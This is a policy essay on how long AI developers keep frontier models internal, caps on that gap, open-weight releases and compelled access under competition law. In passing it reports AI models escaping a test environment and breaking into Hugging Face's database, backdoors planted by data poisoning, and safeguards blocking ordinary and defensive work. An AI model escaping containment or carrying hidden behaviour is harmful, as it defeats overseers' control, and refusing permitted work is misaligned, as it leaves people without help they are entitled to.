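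That benefit disappears if the public has to wait longer too. When Amodei announced the rule, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved. Its researchers therefore had to wait two weeks, while the public had to wait indefinitely. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which would have narrowed the gap for that model, but the press reports don't give the amount.

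A company that voluntarily waited 90 days would put itself at a serious disadvantage. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a rival that didn't wait could erase most of a normal lead. This is a good reason to put the longer period into law. If a rule made the developer release a model first and wait afterwards, rivals could also use that model for their own research while its maker could not, unless the wait applied to everyone.

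### How a cap could fail

A release deadline could lead companies to cut their tests short, depending on when the period starts. If it starts at first internal use, a company that needs another two months for testing can take them before its staff begin work with the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended earlier testing anyway, on the grounds that internal use can itself endanger the public. An incident in July 2026 confirmed this risk. Models inside OpenAI, some of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Testing before internal use delays the company's own use of the model, but it doesn't force anyone to publish an unsafe one.

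Some gap may also be useful. AI Frontiers suggests treating the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms can use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything similar. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that the best policy against misuse might be to keep the gap wide, so that defenders stay as far ahead as possible. Its author expects delay to reduce misuse in the near term but probably increase it in the long term, because people would have less practice with each new level of capability and the eventual jump would be larger. Narrowing the gap is probably riskier for biological weapons than for hacking, since defence is harder, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less hindrance to defenders.

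A wide gap between internal and public models also creates a security risk. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign rival that wants to reach the frontier must steal models while they are still internal. The further ahead an internal model is, the more it is worth stealing. A cap on the gap would make theft less rewarding, though partly by letting the rival use or imitate the model legally sooner. The value of a short delay before public release probably depends on whether defenders can use the model during that time. A sensible cap would allow a longer delay for a model with a dangerous ability, provided that defenders got access immediately.

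Governments may also restrict public release. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that officials wanted GPT-5.6 restricted to a small number of partners. In a memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was approving access "customer by customer". A company under a six-month cap could comply with both the cap and such a request only if it stopped using the model itself. The law would have to provide for this, and officials who wanted the model for their own work might object.

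A company could also meet the deadline with a product that nobody finds useful. It might weaken the public version, price it out of reach or limit how much each customer can use. *Model access for third-parties* lists these tactics alongside plain delay, and adds that insiders can train a model further for their own tasks when outsiders can't. In a discussion below the essay, a researcher at Forethought complained that Fable often blocked ordinary strategy research, probably by mistake. Safeguards can widen the gap even when the company means well. A time cap is especially easy to evade in this way because any release would satisfy it. The rule should therefore compare the version staff use with the one outsiders can actually use, taking price and usage limits into account. Even a recent release leaves a gap if the public version refuses to help with AI research and the internal one doesn't.

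Splitting a model up is harder to prevent. A company could train one system to write code, another to plan experiments and a third to check the results, each scoring within the cap. Together they might be far ahead of anything public. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that call on other systems and change the code those systems depend on, which makes it hard to say where one system ends. Companies also update internal models continuously, because no customers need a stable version. A developer could claim that each update was a new model with a new six-month allowance. It would be better to test the whole set of tools that a research team uses, and to start the six months when any part of it first exceeds the cap.

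Many internal models were never meant to be products. Researchers train some to try out an idea and then delete them, and requiring a company to build a product around each one would be pointless. But a general exemption for research would defeat the cap, since AI research is the internal use that its supporters fear most. The rule could exempt studying a model but not using it to design, train or test its successors. OpenAI's mathematics models would be hard to classify, because a company may begin by studying such a model and end up depending on it. A limit on the computing power used to run an exempt model would catch some of these shifts.

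Companies may comply with these rules in form only. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy as a separate document. He doubts that anyone can define a required risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. One advantage of a cap is that outsiders can see whether a company has released a model. It is harder for them to see whether the company is still using a better one internally, which is a problem for every proposal to share the best model.

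### What current law reaches

Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a developer puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those made and used solely for scientific research. But the developer has to produce a detailed report on a general-purpose model only when it places that model on the market. Until then, the main document is a high-level safety framework, and the developer decides which later changes are important enough to require a new assessment.

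California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use. Both depend on how "extensively" a company uses a model, but neither defines the word. New York's law also requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to ask, but not which models exist. Companies must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is weaker on internal use. It would let officials demand model weights, but its penalties would apply only once a company released the system.

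Some of these duties may widen the gap between internal and public models. SB 53 makes large developers publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. That takes time, and the company can use the model while it prepares the report. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the rules that have delayed public release or could. It raises the same concern about making companies liable for serious harm, since they might hold back releases while continuing to use the models internally.

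A federal bill that Anthropic promoted in late 2026 would also restrict releases. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, a judge could stop a company from releasing a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The report mentions no duty to release safer models and no power to stop a company from using a blocked model itself. Amodei's November principles come closer to addressing the gap between internal and public models. As Constantin describes them, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and the waiting period would restrict what they could do with it.

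## The anti-monopoly case for releasing model weights

A developer that released every model on time would still control the servers. It could raise the price, close an account or switch the service off, and a government could order it to. When the US export control ended public access to Fable 5 in June 2026, customers had no copy of the model. People who download an open-weight model keep a copy, which is why many critics of AI monopolies want developers to publish their weights.

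### What a copy is worth

Once model weights are on somebody else's machine, the developer can't withdraw them, charge more for them, or stop them from answering certain kinds of question. This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, recounts that Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack and that the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could run on their own servers. Trusted access is supposed to help defenders like these, but only if the developer has already approved them.

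Most users don't have suitable servers, but any company with enough hardware can offer an open-weight model to customers. A customer whom one host turns away can go to another, and the Manhattan Institute says that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on that kind of test.

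Outsiders can also study and change an open-weight model. UK AISI does some of its own safety research on such models because the work requires the weights. Forethought's argument that the prospect of inspection discourages secret loyalties applies here too. But inspection may not reveal a secret loyalty. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The institute calls it "challenging if not impossible" to prove that a model has no hidden instructions. Publishing the weights therefore makes a secret loyalty riskier for the company, but it doesn't assure users that the model has none.

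Governments have less power over downloaded copies of a model than over a model offered only as a service. They can ban companies from hosting a foreign model or selling products built on it, but they can't delete the copies that people in other countries already have.

However, a user keeps only the version they downloaded. That copy becomes a weaker defence as others gain access to better models, and nobody has to release a successor's weights. Meta became known for open models with Llama, but Epoch AI's table of models lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through hosted access. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely adapted open-weight models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way.

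### The industry's letter

The anti-monopoly case got its broadest industry backing in an open letter of 24 July 2026. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. By 3 August, Microsoft's version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

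The signatories argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure and would leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They say open weights create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application makers as well as among model developers. They add that closed models are not safe by default, because they can fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't detect.

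The letter's signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but they don't ask it to make anyone publish anything. The timing helps explain this. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter while opposing a possible ban. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to head off American limits on open weights.

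Many of the signatories would profit from cheap, plentiful models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers, and dozens of smaller companies build products on models they didn't train. Most signatories therefore risk little by supporting openness, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. OpenAI and Google have more to lose, but signing did not commit either to release its best model.

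### Altman on concentrated power

Sam Altman's statements in 2026 show that someone can accept much of the anti-monopoly argument without publishing the strongest weights. In April, OpenAI issued new principles that opposed the concentration of power in a few companies, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In a podcast interview on 23 August, Altman said he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. He thought this could happen because people afraid of AI escaping human control might give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a veiled reference to Amodei.

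Three weeks later Altman was more specific, warning that one country or one laboratory could end up with too much power, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026).

OpenAI is one of the few laboratories he could have meant. Wheatley notes that its most powerful models remain closed and that it released two open-weight models in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI scored the larger open model at 140.8 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later without its weights, at 150.0. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, the difference is about seven months of progress.

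Altman's position is consistent if he thinks wide hosted access is enough to spread power. He has said OpenAI will put AI "in the hands of people", and hundreds of millions do use ChatGPT. But the case for open weights is that people should not have to depend on OpenAI continuing to offer the service on acceptable terms.

### Permission and obligation

Most advocates of open weights want the law to allow developers to publish them. People often confuse this with requiring publication, which is a very different policy, because the same arguments about monopoly appear in support of both.

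If developers are allowed but not required to release weights, the check on monopoly comes from the companies that are behind. A developer without the best model may publish its weights to win users, embarrass a rival or build a market for its other products. If it is close enough behind, the leader can't charge monopoly prices or keep a capability to itself for long. The company with a decisive capability has the least reason to release its weights, so the protection depends on how quickly another developer catches up.

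A sharing requirement would bind the leading developer. The strictest version would require every developer to publish the weights of its strongest model, which would immediately end exclusive control of that model. It would also end most of the income that pays for training, and give the model to every criminal and hostile state with the hardware to run it. None of the main proposals goes that far. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a company controlling the frontier can start to see itself as the technology's governor, and that good intentions "are not a governance system". This is a good argument against letting the company decide alone, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have to publish weights or give a public body a say in who gets access.

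### An exemption in return for releases

American laboratories want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability under competition law when they cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation.

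The institute's main concern is China. It cites a Hugging Face report in which Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models. American releases are voluntary and irregular, so a start-up can't plan around the next one. A release schedule would fix that, and the institute hopes companies would then build on American weights instead of Chinese weights.

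The published versions would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. It describes the result as a more dynamic ecosystem "underneath" the frontier, where the laboratories would keep their models closed.

The bargain is therefore a fairly weak guard against exclusive control. A model that could break into military networks would fail the risk evaluation, so its developer would keep it. A laboratory could also decline the safe harbour and take on no obligations. It is unclear how tempting the offer would be, because the laboratories disagree about how much they need it. According to Infobae, Amodei said that companies could not coordinate a slowdown without an antitrust exemption, while Altman replied that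 they could begin earning public trust without waiting for one. The safe harbour might even add to the concentration of power if it let the leading laboratories cooperate on more than security, so its limits would matter as much as the release schedule.

The bargain could keep customers from becoming dependent on the leading developers. A hospital that could expect a decent new open model every six months, say, would have a fallback if its supplier raised prices or withdrew the service. That protects people against ordinary market power, which competition law can also do in other ways.

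### Small models as stand-ins

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and call for a mandate, though for much smaller models. Any laboratory that released a frontier model would also have to publish an "analog", a small model trained on the same data and then distilled from the large one. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (roughly, weights) as the original. It would be released within one to three months of the original's deployment, under a permissive licence and with enough documentation for others to reproduce the work. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and then compulsory.

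Upadhyay and colleagues make a research case, arguing that a safety technique developed on a small model often works on a larger one. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters and found an adjustment to its internal activity that almost disabled the backdoor. They translated the adjustment for two larger models, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. The larger of the two had only three billion parameters. Kimi K3, the largest open model of mid-2026, has nearly a thousand times as many, so the claim that such results apply to frontier models goes far beyond this evidence.

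The estimated cost is about $93,000 per model for an analog with eight billion parameters, around a thousandth of what the original costs to train. For a frontier model the size of Kimi K3, the 0.5% minimum would be 14 billion parameters, and the cost would be higher, though still trivial for the company.

The mandate would let outsiders learn something about models they can't inspect. If a developer hid a loyalty in the training data, researchers might find traces of it in the analog. But the developer would be the one making the analog and could leave the loyalty out, and Upadhyay and colleagues propose audits mainly to check that companies comply. The analog also wouldn't match the original's abilities, because their proposal requires that it not be a commercial substitute.

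More importantly for exclusive control, the duty begins only when a laboratory releases its frontier model. A company that used its best model only internally would not have to provide an analog. One of the suggested penalties, a temporary ban on releasing further models, could even leave the public further behind. The proposal would work better against hidden monopolies if the duty began with internal deployment.

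### How close open models are

Without a mandate to share the strongest models, the anti-monopoly case depends on how far open models lag behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available with the best models of any kind from earlier dates. On average, it had to go back four months to find a best model that was not statistically better than the open one, and six months to find one with a lower estimated score. The capability gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

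Other measurements show open models further behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI acknowledges the same problem and suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to well-known tests.

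Cyber ability matters more for exclusive control than an average across subjects. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer model, on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it casts doubt on whether the gap is closing steadily.

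Kimi K3 is the most important recent release. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. News Anyway gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about 75% more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before the weights came out, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its cyber abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open-weight model so far at offensive tasks but well behind the leading American models. It completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

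Open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already limit what the leading developers can charge for ordinary commercial uses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider these two models capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But a rival that is good at everyday coding would not constrain a developer whose model could do something no other model can.

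A lag in months can also hide how far ahead the leader is. On 17 June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Claude Fable 5 scored 60. When the leader makes a big jump, the lag in months barely changes at first, because the best open model still matches the same older model. The lag grows only as time passes without an open model matching the new one.

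### The models that nobody can measure

All these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. If a developer had a model two years ahead of everyone else's and used it only internally, Epoch AI would still have found a lag of four months, because the secret model would have had no score. Epoch AI's table lists one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but leaves its score blank. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

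If open models are four months behind the best released ones, and released models are three to six months behind internal ones, then open models are seven to ten months behind what developers' own staff can use. The gap would be larger if internal models were further ahead than outsiders guess.

Distillation gives another reason for caution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to the Manhattan Institute. If he is right, open models keep up with closed ones partly because their makers can train on the closed models' answers. They can't do that with a model that nobody outside the company can use. A developer that stopped giving outsiders access to its best models would hide its lead and probably lengthen it, so open models may be least able to keep up in the situation their advocates fear.

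UK AISI also cautions that its result for GLM-5.2 doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in cyber ability made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### What publishing costs

OpenAI was able to pull back the internal model that had hacked its way onto the internet, but it could not have done so if it had published the weights. The July letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can only warn people about it.

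Publishing weights also gives up the safeguards that run on the developer's servers, and UK AISI warns that people who have the weights can often easily reverse a model's trained refusals. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. Kimi K3's did not stop it from helping evaluators with offensive cyber work. But OpenAI's gpt-oss matched or beat every DeepSeek model in a CAISI test of resistance to hijacking by outsiders, so developers have some control over how robust an open model is at release, though they can't control what users do to it afterwards.

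The benefits are also uneven, because few people can run the largest models themselves. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than any single chip has, so running it takes data-centre equipment. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Until small models catch up, most people have to rely on hosts, and their protection against being cut off depends on having several hosts that don't all answer to the same government.

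### The argument from marginal risk

Defenders of open weights have long replied that critics should measure how much risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. By this measure, a model that gives instructions anyone can find in a library adds very little risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most did not measure this added risk. Later that year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view, advising the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

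In cyber security, that evidence is now much stronger. When developers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix is visible in the public code before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A skilled person could already do this, but a cheap model that anybody can download lets many more people do it. UK AISI now treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, much like the adaptation buffer that AI Frontiers suggested.

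Defenders benefit from open models too, as Hugging Face did. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an attack and few hospitals have such engineers.

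Now that Kimi K3's weights are public, an American company that publishes a model no more capable than K3 adds little risk, apart from anything its model does unusually well. This makes the Manhattan Institute's bargain easier to defend. But if each developer may publish something slightly better than the last open model, a long series of small improvements could make a very dangerous ability public without any one release looking reckless. An evaluator would need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with what is already available.

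The marginal-risk argument also fits awkwardly with the case against monopoly. It implies that a release is safest when people can already get something equivalent, but such a release doesn't break anyone's exclusive control. To do that, a developer would have to publish an ability that outsiders lack, which would add the full risk of that ability. Releasing weights avoids this conflict when the ability helps people defend themselves much more than it helps them attack, or when people already have it through a service they might lose. The conflict remains for a model whose main distinction is that it can break into hospitals and power stations.

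## Access by competition law and compulsory licence

A court can order a company to share one asset with the rivals who need it, for a fair price, which is narrower than publishing a model's weights for everyone. American courts have ordered such sharing of railways and telephone networks, and European courts of television listings and technical information about Windows. For a frontier model, the order would probably require hosted access, so the developer would keep its weights, many of its safeguards and much of its income.

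Competition lawyers call an asset an essential facility if rivals need it and can't reasonably duplicate it. Courts rarely order a company to share one, because even a monopolist can normally choose its customers.

### The American doctrine

The first case was *Terminal Railroad* in 1912. A group of railway companies had bought two bridges and a ferry company at St Louis, which gave the group control of every crossing of the Mississippi there. The government wanted the Supreme Court to break the group up, according to *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021). The Court instead told the group to admit other railways on fair terms, and left the companies to work out those terms under the threat of a break-up.

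No court used the doctrine by name until 1977, in a dispute over whether a second football team could play in a stadium in Washington. Six years later an appeals court set out the best-known test. AT&T, which ran most of the country's local telephone lines, had refused to connect them to MCI, a young long-distance company. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the court asked for four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
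2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The same court later read the fourth part to include any legitimate business reason for refusing.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court reached a similar result without relying on the essential facilities doctrine. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and a smaller company owned the fourth. They had sold a joint ticket for years, but the larger company ended it and wouldn't sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The rival's share of the market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up sales that used to be profitable and had no convincing reason except to hurt its rival.

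The Court took a narrower view of liability in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to let rivals use parts of its local telephone network, and a customer of one rival claimed that Verizon had broken antitrust law by filling rivals' orders badly. The Court rejected the claim. It placed *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of liability and said it had never endorsed the essential facilities doctrine. Verizon had not stopped selling anything it once sold willingly, since the services in question had existed only inside the company until the 1996 law required it to offer them to rivals. The Court also feared that forced sharing would discourage investment, help competitors collude, and make judges act as central planners who set prices and quantities. It saw no need for the essential facilities doctrine where a regulator could already order access.

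Phillip Areeda, a Harvard law professor, complained in *Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles* (1989) that courts used the "essential facilities" label without explaining when a duty to share begins. He wanted orders to share to be exceptional, and thought a court should never impose a duty that it could not explain or reasonably supervise. He considered the problem beyond the reach of antitrust law if access required the kind of day-to-day control that a regulatory agency exercises.

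Guggenberger regards many of the objections as persistent myths. He argues that the Chicago School, the movement of free-market lawyers and economists that turned courts against the doctrine, focused on rewarding innovation and neglected competition in adjacent or future markets. He also thinks critics exaggerate how hard access orders are to administer and ignore the alternatives. *Terminal Railroad* gives him some support, because the Court made the companies negotiate instead of setting prices itself. But a bridge stays the same for decades, while companies negotiating over a frontier model might have to start again every few months.

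### The European tests

European law has kept more of the doctrine. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission (2026), which enforces that rule, published guidelines in September on how it interprets the main cases.

In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, the only one that covered the whole country. The EU's highest court did not support the publisher's claim, because it could sell its paper by post and through shops and kiosks. The court held that a company must share something it built for its own business only if the asset is indispensable to the applicant, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that applicant, and the owner has no objective justification for refusing.

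*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting sales of medicines. Drug companies had organised their own work around it, so a competing data company could hardly sell reports in any other format. Because copyright protected the map, the judges added the condition that the refusal to license it had to block a new product that customers wanted. An applicant that only meant to copy the owner's product would not qualify. They also held that a licence could be required even if the owner had never traded the asset, as long as potential buyers existed.

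In *Microsoft* (2007), makers of server software needed technical information to make their products work properly with Windows. A lower EU court upheld the Commission's order that Microsoft disclose it, and accepted that a refusal could be abusive if it held back technical development, even if it did not block a specific new product. Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024) describes this as a considerable loosening of the earlier criteria.

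The most recent change came from a case about electric car charging. In 2018 the Italian company Enel X asked Google to make its app for finding and booking charging stations work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, saying first that only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later citing security and the resources needed to write a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of the ruling that followed, such a refusal can be an abuse if the platform would make the app more attractive, even if the app can do business without it.

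The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that *Bronner* protects a company's property and its incentive to invest in what it builds for itself. If a company builds a platform for outsiders to use, admitting one more outsider doesn't fundamentally change its business model. Google could still refuse if access was technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it had to write the template within a reasonable time, but could charge a fair price that reflected the cost and left it an appropriate benefit.

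Under the Commission's guidelines, the strict *Bronner* conditions apply if a dominant company developed an asset solely for its own use. If it developed the asset for others to use, or cuts off an existing customer that competes with it, an applicant for access doesn't have to show that the asset is indispensable. The guidelines bind only the Commission, though national courts may be guided by them, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse*.

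### Is a frontier model indispensable?

Competition law would not compel access to most models on sale. A software company that Anthropic turned away could go to OpenAI or Google, or run an open-weight model that was some months behind. The European Commission normally treats an asset as replaceable if any real or potential substitute exists, even a less advantageous one. An American claim would fail at an earlier step, because it requires monopoly power, and a company with two or three close competitors is hardly a monopolist.

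The case for compelled access was briefly stronger with Claude Mythos Preview. A security firm paid to find software flaws could have argued that no older model was a substitute, and that Anthropic had given the new model to some 40 organisations but not to the firm. The time a rival needs to duplicate an asset is relevant under European law. But OpenAI was offering its own cyber model to vetted defenders later the same year, so the argument would have weakened before a court could hear it.

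Supporters of compulsory sharing worry most about a developer with a decisive capability that nobody else can match. Indispensability is easiest to prove against such a developer, because outsiders have no equivalent, but other parts of the tests are difficult to meet.

### A model that was never on sale

If a developer keeps its best model for its own researchers, an American court would probably treat a rival's demand for access as it treated the one in *Trinko*, because the model is used only inside the company and there are no earlier sales to resume. Under *Aspen*, the rival would have to show that the developer gave up profit to exclude it. That could be hard to show, since building a better model may well be the most profitable use of the current one.

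European law can apply even if the developer has never sold access to its model, because *IMS Health* accepts a potential market. But a model built solely for internal work falls under *Bronner*, so a rival must also show that the refusal would eliminate all effective competition from that rival. A rival with a reasonably good model of its own would struggle to prove this until it was close to being driven out of the market. If intellectual property protects the model, the rival must also plan to offer more than a duplicate of the developer's products.

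A developer that already sells older models is harder to classify. A rival could say that the developer runs a platform for outsiders, as Google does, and that the newest model belongs on it. The developer could answer that it built this model for research and may never sell it. *Android Auto* doesn't settle this dispute, because Google had already opened the same platform to other companies' apps.

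This distinction gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to share. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself has the protection of *Bronner*, while one that gives a few partners access has arguably built the model for others and faces the looser test. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against even a limited release.

Competition law also helps only some of the outsiders who might want access, typically companies that compete with the owner or want to. A parliamentary oversight office doesn't sell anything, so it would have trouble showing that a refusal had shut it out of a market, even if it badly needed the model to check what the government was buying. Forethought's fear of a coup is also not a complaint about competition.

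### The terms of access

A court that ordered access would have to set standards for the service as well as a price, because a developer could technically comply while giving the rival a slow, rationed or weakened service, much as it could under a release deadline. The court would also have to decide whether the order covered the next model, due in a few months, and who would get priority when the developer ran short of chips.

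Disputes over the terms of compelled access can last for years, as *Microsoft* shows. The company lost in court in 2007, and in 2008 the Commission fined it another €899 million for charging unreasonable prices for the information it had to share. Areeda warned about this difficulty of supervising orders to share. AI developers, however, already publish prices and usage limits for their ordinary customers, which a court could use for comparison. An order to treat a rival like any other customer is therefore much easier to supervise than an order to sell something that has no customers.

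Developers would also cite security as a reason to refuse access. A rival could use hosted access to distil the model, and a model with dangerous abilities might need safeguards that the rival didn't want. Under *Android Auto*, a company may refuse access to protect the security or integrity of its platform. Harm to third parties, such as an attack on a hospital carried out with the model's help, falls outside this ground, though a developer would surely raise it as an objective justification. Judges would then have to evaluate claims about an unreleased model made by the company that wanted to keep it exclusive.

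### Zapata Sevilla's stricter standard

Zapata Sevilla expects disputes over access to frontier models because the few companies that can afford to build them also sell applications. He still wants a strict standard for compelling access, because he thinks the large technology companies compete fiercely to create new markets and will invest less if rivals can claim a share of every success. He rejects the assumption that their monopoly profits always cover the risk, and cites Windows Phone and Google Plus as expensive failures.

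He concedes that requiring indispensability may be too strict in digital markets, where no physical or legal limit stops a rival from creating an alternative. He would relax that requirement and examine the owner's justification more closely. Borrowing from *Aspen*, he would find a refusal abusive only if objective evidence showed that excluding competitors was the only explanation for it, for instance if the owner had sacrificed short-term profit to harm them. He opposes special access rules for AI, partly because more than twenty years of supposedly temporary telecoms regulation have led to more regulation.

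His article predates *Android Auto*, where the court ruled the other way for platforms that serve outsiders. His test would also allow nearly every case of exclusive control. A developer with a decisive internal model could truthfully say that the model speeds up its research, that releasing it would be dangerous, or that it needs the chips, and any one of these reasons would be enough. His argument about investment is stronger against orders that reach ordinary commercial models, since those sales pay for training. It is weaker against a narrow duty that applies only when one company's lead threatens to become permanent, because by then the company has earned a large reward, and being wrong would do much more harm than cancelling a few projects.

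### Developers that compete with their customers

The most practical proposal in this area does not cover secret models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), focuses on companies that build applications on someone else's model. It cites an estimate that these companies paid over $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the supply, and all three also sell their own applications.

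In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler want Congress or the states to forbid this. Under their rule, a model provider could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with it, or use customers' data to copy their products. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare the rule to the duties lawmakers once placed on railways and telephone companies. They also note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act to generative AI, although the act already bans similar conduct by large platforms.

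A second dispute began in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor, another coding tool, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*). OpenAI said that Musk's companies had violated contracts before and that it couldn't rely on SpaceX to respect its terms. Cursor's chief executive replied that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports, however, that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and that users could still reach them with their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

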